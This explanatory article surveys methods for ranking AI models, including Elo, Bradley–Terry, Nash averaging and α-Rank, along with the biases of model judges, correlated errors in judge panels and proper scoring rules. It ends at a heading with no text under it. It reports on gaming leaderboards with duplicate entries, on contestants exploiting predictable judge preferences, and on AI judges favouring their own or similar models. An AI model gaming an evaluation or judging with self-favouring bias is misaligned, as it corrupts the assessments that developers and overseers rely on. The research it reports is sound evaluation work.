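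This makes some sense for people, whose skill changes over their careers. But AI models don't change between releases and can play many games at once, as Daynauth, a researcher at the University of Michigan, explains in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The order of their matches is therefore often arbitrary. An organiser can shuffle the matches many times and average the ratings, but the ranking can still change when the process is repeated. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) did this twice in *Ranking Unraveled*, with 10,000 shuffles each time, and two models swapped places.

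### Bradley–Terry: all matches together

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by using all the results at once. It gives each contestant a strength, θ, and assumes that

Probability that A beats B = e^(θ of A) / (e^(θ of A) + e^(θ of B))

This is Elo's formula in different units, with one unit of θ worth about 174 Elo points. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each contestant's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If A won 60 of 100 matches against B and nobody else took part, A would be 70 Elo points ahead, regardless of the order of the wins. If A and B had won one match each, they would tie.

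LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. It switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. People still often call its scores Elo ratings because LMArena converts the Bradley–Terry strengths to Elo's scale, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

### Contestants with few matches

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on 10 matches or 10,000. TrueSkill, which Gould and colleagues used for SKATE, stores both an estimate of each contestant's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A surprising result changes a newcomer's estimate a lot but barely changes an established contestant's. Glicko, an extension of Elo, also tracks uncertainty.

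To test how much the choice of ranking method matters, Daynauth and colleagues applied Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method to two sets of human votes. The Markov chain method models walkers who move between contestants, usually towards the winner of a match, and ranks contestants by how often the walkers visit them.

One dataset had 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 matches per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 matches between 11 models, with about 500 per model. The researchers fitted each system to three quarters of the matches and used it to predict the rest. The prediction score below is an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. "Order kept" is the share of trios that the system ranked correctly, counting only trios in which one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third.

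| System | Order kept, Arena | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The ranking systems mostly agreed on SLAM, where every model had played about equally often. The rank correlations between them were 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 to 0.94 on the Arena data. When some models have played far more than others, different ranking systems can therefore produce noticeably different leaderboards from the same votes.

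Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others. Elo predicted the Arena matches best, but they advise against it because its rankings depended too much on K and the order of matches. The case for Glicko over Bradley–Terry is mixed, since Glicko predicted the Arena matches better but kept the order of far fewer trios.

### Questions as opponents

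Item response models rate problems and solvers together. Xu and colleagues used one of these, the Rasch model, for MathDuels. It is a Bradley–Terry model in which each attempt is a match between a solver and a problem.

If all solvers attempt the same problems, a Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their raw scores. The model is more useful when solvers attempt different problems. In MathDuels, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not have to solve its own hard problems, so its raw score would slightly overstate its ability, and the Rasch model corrects for this.

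A problem that everyone solves has no finite difficulty in this statistical model, because a lower value would always fit the results better. Xu and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for extreme difficulties. MathDuels had many problems that everyone solved, so the size of the penalty helped determine their estimated difficulty and the ratings of the AI models that wrote them.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

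All of these systems place contestants on a single line from weak to strong, but some results don't fit on a line. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the results form a cycle, which is called intransitivity. Each contestant wins 50% of its matches overall, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then wrongly predict an even match for every pair.

The Bradley–Terry model can't match every possible set of win rates, however many matches are played. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains this limit by comparing the number of pairings with the number of values the model can adjust. Ten contestants have 45 pairings, each with its own win rate, but the model describes them all with nine independent numbers.

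Real programs can form cycles too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted that the second version would beat the first 59% of the time, but it had won only 30%. The paper also extends Elo by giving each player extra numbers to describe its style. This extended version predicted the likely winner correctly in all three pairings, but having several numbers per player no longer gives a simple ranking.

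### Entering the same contestant twice

Now suppose somebody enters an exact copy of C. This alone puts B in the lead with an average win rate of 57%, because B beats both copies 70% of the time. Each C averages 50%. A averages 43%, because it beats B 70% of the time but each C only 30% of the time.

Bradley–Terry has the same problem. It would put B 35 Elo points above the two Cs and A 35 points below them. By these ratings, B should beat A 60% of the time, but A wins 70% of their matches.

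Fleisig and colleagues tested how duplicate models affect rankings, using about 100,000 human votes from LMArena on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model that would help it most if duplicated, then added ten copies of that other model with identical results. The copied model was usually one that the model being helped beat more easily than its close rivals did. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. The experiment assumes that an organiser would accept ten copies and that each would repeat the original's results exactly, so it is better evidence of a weakness in the formula than of what happens on the live leaderboard.

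Ordinary product families can produce a milder version of this effect. When Fleisig and colleagues removed all the models of one family from the data, the remaining models moved by up to four places in the ranking. Removing the same number of votes at random explained only part of this shift.

Giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

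Entering copies of a model can help its developer even if there are no cycles. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A copy would then make no difference if votes were unlimited, but with a limited number, each copy gets a slightly different rating by chance, and the developer can advertise the highest. If two developers have equally good models, each has a 50% chance of coming first, but if one of them enters its model twice, its chance rises to about two thirds.

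Small errors matter because the leading models are close. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first model on LMArena had only a 58% win rate against the twentieth. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes put those models in a different order, all the models involved get the lowest of their ratings, so a copy that scores high by luck gains nothing. They prove that developers can gain little from copies under this rule, and that the possible gain shrinks as votes increase.

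### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that exact copies cannot change the ratings. The organiser doesn't have to identify the copies, because the method adjusts the weight of each opponent automatically. It has four steps:

1. Convert each win rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A win rate of 70% becomes 0.85, 50% becomes 0 and 30% becomes −0.85.
2. Imagine a game in which two players each pick a contestant, possibly at random. A player's payoff is the log-odds that its contestant beats the other player's.
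3. Find a mixture of contestants that no contestant can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of the imagined game. If several mixtures qualify, choose the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
4. Rate each contestant by its average log-odds against this mixture.

A, B and one C each get a third of the weight in the mixture. When a second C enters, A and B keep their thirds, and the two Cs get a sixth each. A's rating is then 0.85 × 1/3 − 0.85 × 1/6 − 0.85 × 1/6 = 0. The others also get 0, so the tie remains.

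One drawback of Nash averaging is that it can ignore many results. If one contestant has better than even odds against every other, it gets all the weight. The others' ratings then depend only on their matches against it, even if the organiser has thousands of results from matches among the others. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harsh.

Ratings can also jump after a tiny change in the results. If A still wins 70% of its matches against B, and B still wins 70% against C, but A wins 49% against C, the three contestants still form a cycle and tie. If A's win rate against C rises to 51%, A gets all the weight and B drops to last, with a rating of −0.85, although none of B's own results changed. A difference of two percentage points could easily be chance in a contest with a few hundred matches per pair.

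The same method can rate contestants on a set of tasks, by letting one imaginary player choose a contestant and the other choose a task. Balduzzi and colleagues did this with the scores of 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. Several AI systems were ahead of the human on the ordinary average, but the human tied for first on the Nash average. The Nash average gives weight only to the tasks that are hardest for the strongest players, so this result reflects the AI systems' weak spots more than their typical performance. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), the method may use only a few tasks. The method also prevents an organiser from giving a task more weight by including it several times.

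Contests between language models usually involve two models and a question. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, developed a rating method that treats this as a game with three players, one choosing the question and two choosing the models. The method resists distortion from duplicate questions as well as duplicate models. In their simulation, when developers kept adding the model with the highest Elo rating, the models gradually specialised in whichever skill the questions tested most often. With the new ratings, the models stayed more varied.

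### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks contestants using a model of evolution. The population begins as copies of a single contestant. Occasionally a different contestant appears, and if it does better against the copies than they do against it, it tends to take over. A contestant's score is the share of time, over the long run, that it makes up the whole population. The parameter α determines how strongly success affects the chance of taking over.

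In the cycle, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B, so each is in place a third of the time. α-Rank can therefore represent a cycle without falsely ranking one of them first. It also works for games with more than two players, where a Nash equilibrium can be impractical to compute.

However, it does not solve the problem of duplicates. When C enters twice, two opponents can replace A, so A's turns become shorter. The table compares the methods after the second C enters, assuming for α-Rank that the better contestant always takes over.

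| Method | A | B | Each C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| Bradley–Terry, in Elo points | −35 | +35 | 0 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α-Rank, share of time | 20% | 40% | 20% |

### Rankings as elections

A contestant that beats every rival more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. Such a contestant may not rank first by average win rate or Elo. If A wins 51 of 100 matches against B and 51 of 100 against C, while B wins 99 of 100 against C, then A is the Condorcet winner. But B has an average win rate of 74% to A's 51%, and Elo would normally rank B first.

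The Kemeny–Young voting rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest results. Here, the order A, B, C contradicts 99 results and B, A, C contradicts 101, so A comes first. Checking every order soon becomes impractical, because 16 contestants can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each contestant a rating and adjusts the ratings to minimise a smoothed count of the contradictions. The paper proves that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest rating. On records of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, the method's rankings fitted unseen games better than Elo's did.

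*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) combines these methods. It uses α-Rank to order 16 candidate programs within each game, then counts each game's ordering as one vote and uses Soft Condorcet Optimization to produce the overall ranking.

Duplicate entries can change the result under some voting rules. If C enters twice in the 70% cycle and each pair plays 100 matches, the best Kemeny–Young order starts with B. That order contradicts 240 results, while any order that starts with A or C contradicts at least 280. The Condorcet winner also isn't always the most useful model. Someone who expects to face many opponents like C would do better with B.

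### Cycles in a judge's preferences

A model judge's preferences can form cycles even if the contestants never play each other. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models on the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. For several trios of models, the researchers counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent.

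With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences among three models formed a cycle (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) on about 4% of instructions when the models differed greatly in quality and about 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every trio. Much of the inconsistency came from the judge favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where position made no difference.

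These cycles largely averaged out over the whole benchmark. No three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates, but the sizes of the leads were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. These inconsistencies affect rankings that depend on one baseline. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

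The researchers therefore compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, a small improvement for many more comparisons. However, they found that comparing a new model with about five well-chosen opponents gave it nearly the same rank as comparing it with all the others.

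Both judges are now outdated, but cycles have not disappeared. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain language models' choices. If a model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that it will prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. All the models violated this condition significantly, and neither noise nor option order could explain the violations. One of the datasets concerns moral dilemmas, so the result is only indirect evidence about how models grade answers.

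### How uncertain is a rating?

The usual way to put an interval around a rating is the bootstrap. A computer draws matches at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as were originally played, then recalculates the ratings. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of a contestant's ratings form its interval. For MathDuels, Xu and colleagues did this 10,000 times, drawing problems instead of matches and always taking the same number from each author.

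A bootstrap measures only how much a score depends on which matches or problems were in the contest. If a judge consistently favours long answers, every resample will contain the same bias, and the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong value. For instance, Gemini 2.5's win rate on the benchmark Arena-Hard was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, each with a margin of at most 2.5 points.

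In June 2026, Kargi and Salinas proposed a way to include the judge's errors in the interval (*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*). They used human votes on 55 models from LMArena and had eight model judges each assess about 25,000 of the same comparisons. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the researchers averaged the differences.

When the judges recorded only who won, they mostly put the models in the right order but exaggerated the gaps between them. Their ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 45.9 Elo points. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to lost information, because a 9 to 8 win counts as much as an 8 to 2 win.

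They therefore converted each score difference *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−β*s*)), and used this probability in the Bradley–Terry model instead of a win or loss. They chose β to match human votes, leaving out all votes on the model they were about to rate. For one judge, β was 0.60, so a lead of half a point counted as a 57% chance of winning and a lead of four points as 92%. The average error fell to 17.9 Elo points, while the order of the models hardly changed.

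The intervals come from a method called conformal prediction. Kargi and Salinas took 27 models with known human ratings and divided each model's error by its bootstrap standard error. To build an interval for a new model, they multiply the 26th smallest of these ratios by the new model's standard error, then add the result to the model's estimated rating and subtract it from that rating. They use the 26th because it is large enough for the interval to contain the model's human rating at least 90% of the time, if the new model resembles the old ones.

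Kargi and Salinas tested the intervals on the other 28 models and repeated this with five random splits. Depending on the judge, the intervals contained the human rating 92.1% to 96.4% of the time. Their typical width was 74 to 143 Elo points, compared with 132 to 261 when the judge's verdicts counted only as wins, ties or losses.

Even the narrowest of these intervals is too wide to separate close rivals, because the 58% win rate of LMArena's first model against its twentieth corresponds to a gap of only 56 points. A developer can still use the intervals to see roughly where a new model stands before anyone has voted on it. But the 90% guarantee is an average over models, so coverage could be much worse for a particular model family, such as the judge's own.

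## How far can a model's verdict on another model be trusted?

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge can't correct its consistent biases. The best-known biases of model judges concern the order of the answers, their length and who wrote them.

### Order and length

An organiser can test whether order affects a judge's verdict by showing it two answers, then swapping them and asking again. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this with five models. The verdict changed with the order in 10.6% to 21.5% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Some judges also change their verdicts by chance, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same results every time the researchers repeated about 500 comparisons. Its verdict still changed in 14.2% of cases when they swapped the answers, so the order must have been the cause.

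Han and Kim had the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. This stops an answer from winning because of its position, but it doubles the number of judgments and can hide a real difference between the answers.

A bias toward length is harder to test for because a longer answer may be better. One method is to estimate how much extra length raises an answer's chance of winning, then calculate the ranking as if all the answers were equally long. When LMArena adjusted its human votes for length and formatting, the ranking changed. People are evidently influenced by these things too, so a judge that matches people closely may have the same bias. Contestants can also exploit any predictable preference to score higher without answering better.

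### Does the judge favour its own work?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models favour their own writing in 2024, using summaries of news articles. In one test, a model scored each summary from 1 to 5. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post about the research, gives an example in which GPT-4 scored its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0. Claude 2's share of the combined score is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, and a share below 0.5 means that GPT-4 preferred its own summary. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to favour them more.

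But GPT-4's summary may simply have been better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies often mistook real differences in quality for bias, and proposes a statistical method to separate the two.

Correct answers help show whether a judge favors its own answers, but they don't fully settle the question. A judge that got a question wrong and then chooses its own answer over a correct one may be biased, or it may be unable to identify the correct answer. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, self-preference can't be the reason it chose its own.

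On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own 30.0% of the time, 6.5 points less often than it chose the others'. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies using this comparison, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

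The remaining bias was not always small. On a set of open-ended instructions, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none, while the 7B, 14B and 32B versions showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. These results cover one family of older models and rely on three other models to decide which answers were worse, but they are a reason not to assume that more capable judges are fairer.

Arena (formerly LMArena) reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This comparison doesn't separate bias from a difference in taste. A model may write the kind of answer it rates highly and rate similar answers from others just as highly.

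### Five judges and the same 4,000 comparisons

An organiser without human votes or ground truth can check a judge only against another judge. Han and Kim tested how well this works. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before collecting the main results, which makes cherry-picking harder.

The researchers took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had voted on in 2025, covering nine models in 33 pairings. The five judges read the same questions and answers without seeing the models' names. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry method to rank the models from each judge's verdicts.

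The table compares the judges with the human votes. Kappa measures agreement on single verdicts, and a value of 0 means chance agreement. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings, and a value of 0 means that half of the 36 pairs among the nine models are in the opposite order.

| Judge | Single verdicts | Rank correlation | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
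| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

On English questions alone, the rank correlation ranged from 0.111 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.944 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Luna's ranking put 16 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order from the voters' ranking, while the other two models' rankings each reversed one.

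Agreement on single verdicts was low for every judge, partly because Han and Kim used only comparisons in which the person had picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Individual votes are also noisy. Over whole rankings, the median rank correlation was 0.67, and it would have been only 0.78 without Luna. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, and researchers often hope that disagreements on single verdicts will average out over a whole ranking.

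Collecting more verdicts didn't always bring a model's choices into line with the voters'. In 23 pairings, voters preferred one side by at least 60% to 40%. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite in 22 of these after just 25 verdicts. Opus 5.5 failed to do so in 8 and Luna in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pairing. As verdicts accumulate, a judge whose preferences differ from the voters' will usually get closer to its own ranking than to theirs.

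Compared with the voters, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies. The voters ranked the older Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. But knowing who made a judge is not enough to predict its bias, because Haiku 4.5 marked down models from its own developer, Anthropic, and Luna favoured Anthropic's models over those of its own developer, OpenAI.

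A second model's opinion helped only by removing some of a less accurate model's wrong conclusions. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairings with a statistically clear winner, but both were wrong about the same one, so comparing their verdicts would not have exposed the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion in 14 pairings and was right in 7. When Han and Kim also required Haiku to agree, 8 conclusions remained and 7 were right, but the other 15 pairings had no conclusion. An organiser with only the verdicts couldn't tell whether a second opinion was removing errors or adding nothing.

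The study measures agreement with voters, and voters can be wrong. Opus 5.5 may have given more weight to accuracy and less to presentation, which would make it a better judge for some purposes. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result is weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, although they give a practical reason. The finding that rankings depend on the judge doesn't rely on the voters being right, because the judges also disagreed with one another.

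### Why a panel helps less than expected

Organisers often use several judges, hoping that if one makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

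Most panels fall in between. Suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but 10% of the questions mislead every judge and the judges' other errors are independent. The majority of three judges is then right 86.9% of the time, and even a thousand such judges couldn't do better than 90%. Mistakes that models tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers on multiple-choice exams. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Some of this agreement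 is to be expected, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated stronger ones. This is a serious problem for anyone using today's models to evaluate a more capable one.

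Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with nine judges and 39 models. They measured the similarity of two models by how often the models gave the same answers, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The judges then marked written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

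Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. A judge can therefore be biased even if it isn't competing in the contest. They also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, the judges on a panel will become less independent of one another as they improve.

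How many independent opinions does a panel really provide? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

If *k* judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the judges are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

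The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that estimate. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and on 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong.

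The "right" answer in this experiment was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Kohli's comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to panels, because an organiser without the answers wouldn't know which judge was best. The average member was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. A panel helps protect against choosing a bad judge, but unanimity is much weaker evidence than it seems. This matters in LivingArena, where a question entered the contest only if all three judges approved it.

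Models also tend to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons. In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim also describe an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. A voter with unusual taste would produce the same pattern, so neither figure isolates the judges' shared errors.

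### When the contestants are also the judges

In some schemes, the contestants mark each other's work, with no outside judges. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) and *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also have the models write the questions. *LLMs Judge Themselves* uses questions from existing benchmarks and from sets that GPT-4 wrote. The schemes differ in how they combine the votes and in whether a model may vote on its own answer.

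| Study | How it combines the votes | Votes for oneself | Correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loi and colleagues | Average score from 1 to 5, with more weight for models that score well | Count | 0.87 (33 models) |
| *LLMs Judge Themselves* | Kemeny–Young order for each question, then the average rank | Tested both ways | 0.71 to 0.94 (6 models) |
| Guo and colleagues | Points for rank in maths, scores out of 100 in programming | Banned | 0.71 in maths (8 models) |

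AutoBench's correlation comes from an earlier public run of the project. In their own experiment, Loi and colleagues used twelve small open models and compared the result with exams. Every model scored every answer. A judge's weight in the next round was its own average score as a contestant, divided by the sum of all the models' averages. This is meant to give better models more influence, although a model that answers well isn't necessarily a good judge.

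The weights hardly differed in practice, because the final scores ranged only from 3.58 to 4.17. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 73% on the MMLU-Pro exam and received 9.0% of the total weight, while the weakest got 8% and received 7.8%. Equal weights would have been 8.3% each. The rank correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.78 with all twelve judges and 0.61 with gpt-oss-20b as the only judge, so having more judges may have helped, but the weighting can't have contributed much. Loi and colleagues also warn of an "echo chamber" in which models reward weaknesses they share.

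*LLMs Judge Themselves* provides the clearest test of self-votes. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0 out of six, while the other models gave it 3.9. Counting its own votes moved its final rank from 4.02 to 3.98. The largest change for any model on that set was 0.31 of a place. One vote in six seldom changes the order when rankings are combined by the Kemeny–Young method.

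This protects against a single biased voter, but not against a group with the same bias. The six models were three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models, so any bias toward models from the same company would have favored both companies equally. With five GPT models and one Claude model, the bias might not have cancelled out.

Guo and colleagues found a possible case of such loyalty, although no model in their league could vote for itself. In programming, OpenAI's three models gave each other's answers an average of 79.9 points and other companies' answers 70.9. For the two DeepSeek models, the gap was less than one point. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have written better programs. Comparing these scores with the scores other companies' models gave the same answers would help separate quality from bias.

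The correlations in the table show that contestants can rank models roughly as people do. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), where 66 models judged one another in pairs, the correlation with human judgements reached 97%. But models that differ greatly are much easier to rank than close rivals, and agreement on individual questions can be far weaker. On one set of questions in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, the median per-question correlation was 0.57 with the combined ranking and at most 0.37 with any one judge. These schemes are therefore better for producing a rough leaderboard than for deciding whether a particular answer is good.

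### Outside panels, hidden names and checklists

An outside panel removes self-votes and stops contestants from gaining by marking down their rivals. It doesn't remove judges' bias towards models similar to themselves, so an organiser should choose judges whose mistakes overlap as little as possible with each other's and with the contestants'. Company names are only a rough guide to this overlap. Han and Kim suggest having people label a small set of examples for the task and using it to find a suitable judge. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's verdicts on each contestant against ground truth, because the same judge can be too generous to some models and too strict with others.

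Another option is to train a judge on human votes. Arena reports that its trained judge predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Training on votes makes sense if the aim is to predict what users will like, but the judge may also learn voters' preference for long or attractively formatted answers.

Removing the names from answers is easy, but it leaves each model's style intact. Han and Kim's judges saw no names and still favoured particular companies. Rewording the answers can disguise the style too. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that some changes of this kind made judges more accurate, but others did not help. Rewording can also introduce errors or improve a clumsy answer, so the judge no longer assesses exactly what the contestant wrote.

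Checkable criteria leave less for the judge to decide. An organiser can ask whether each report gives the correct total, names its sources and answers all four questions, instead of asking which of two reports is better. A program can check some of these points, and a judge can sometimes test the product itself. In November 2026, Arena found that evaluation improved when AI agents tried out applications.

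Judges can make the same mistakes when their criteria still need interpretation. Guo and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer and scoring criteria, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others remained. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, using written marking criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and more expensive versions did not remove the correlation. Even when set to high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Details left out of the criteria may be part of the cause, because every judge may fill them in the same way.

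## Can models be rewarded for honest assessment when the right answer is unknown?

If an organiser will eventually learn the right answer, it can use a proper scoring rule to reward a judge for honesty. The judge states a probability instead of a verdict, and the organiser scores that probability against what turned out to be true. A scoring rule is proper if a judge gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

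The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome, and a higher score is better. Suppose a judge believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The table shows the score it can expect for each probability it might state. The last column uses the difference between probability and outcome without squaring it.

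| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.29 | −1.39 | 0.30 |

The Brier and log scores are both best on average when the judge reports its true belief, 70%. The plain difference isn't proper, because the judge does best by claiming to be certain. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, while a judge that gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

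### Predicting whether an AI system was right

A competition run by AIMS, a lab at Stanford University, uses the Brier score to find programs that can predict the results of AI evaluations. According to *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each program receives a question and a description of an AI system, including its name, developer, release date and harness. The program estimates the probability that the system answered correctly, without running it. The test questions come from benchmarks that the organisers keep private. AIMS accepted entries until 20 November, as it announced in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

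For each pairing of a system and a benchmark, a program predicts the same set of results six times, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's other results on that benchmark. Entrants can write a function that chooses which results to see. The function receives the available results one at a time and can't go back to one it has skipped. The final score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores, with weights of 0.1 for the first and last and 0.2 for the others. In AIMS's illustration, a program's Brier score improves from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31, and its final score is 0.14.

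A program that always says 50% scores 0.25, which is an easy baseline to beat. If a system gets 80% of a benchmark right, a program that says 80% for every question scores 0.16 without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. A score of 0.14 on that benchmark is only slightly better than predicting the system's average every time.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but an entrant trying only to come first might still exaggerate in case it gets lucky. This problem matters less when the score covers many predictions.

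### Scoring one judge against another

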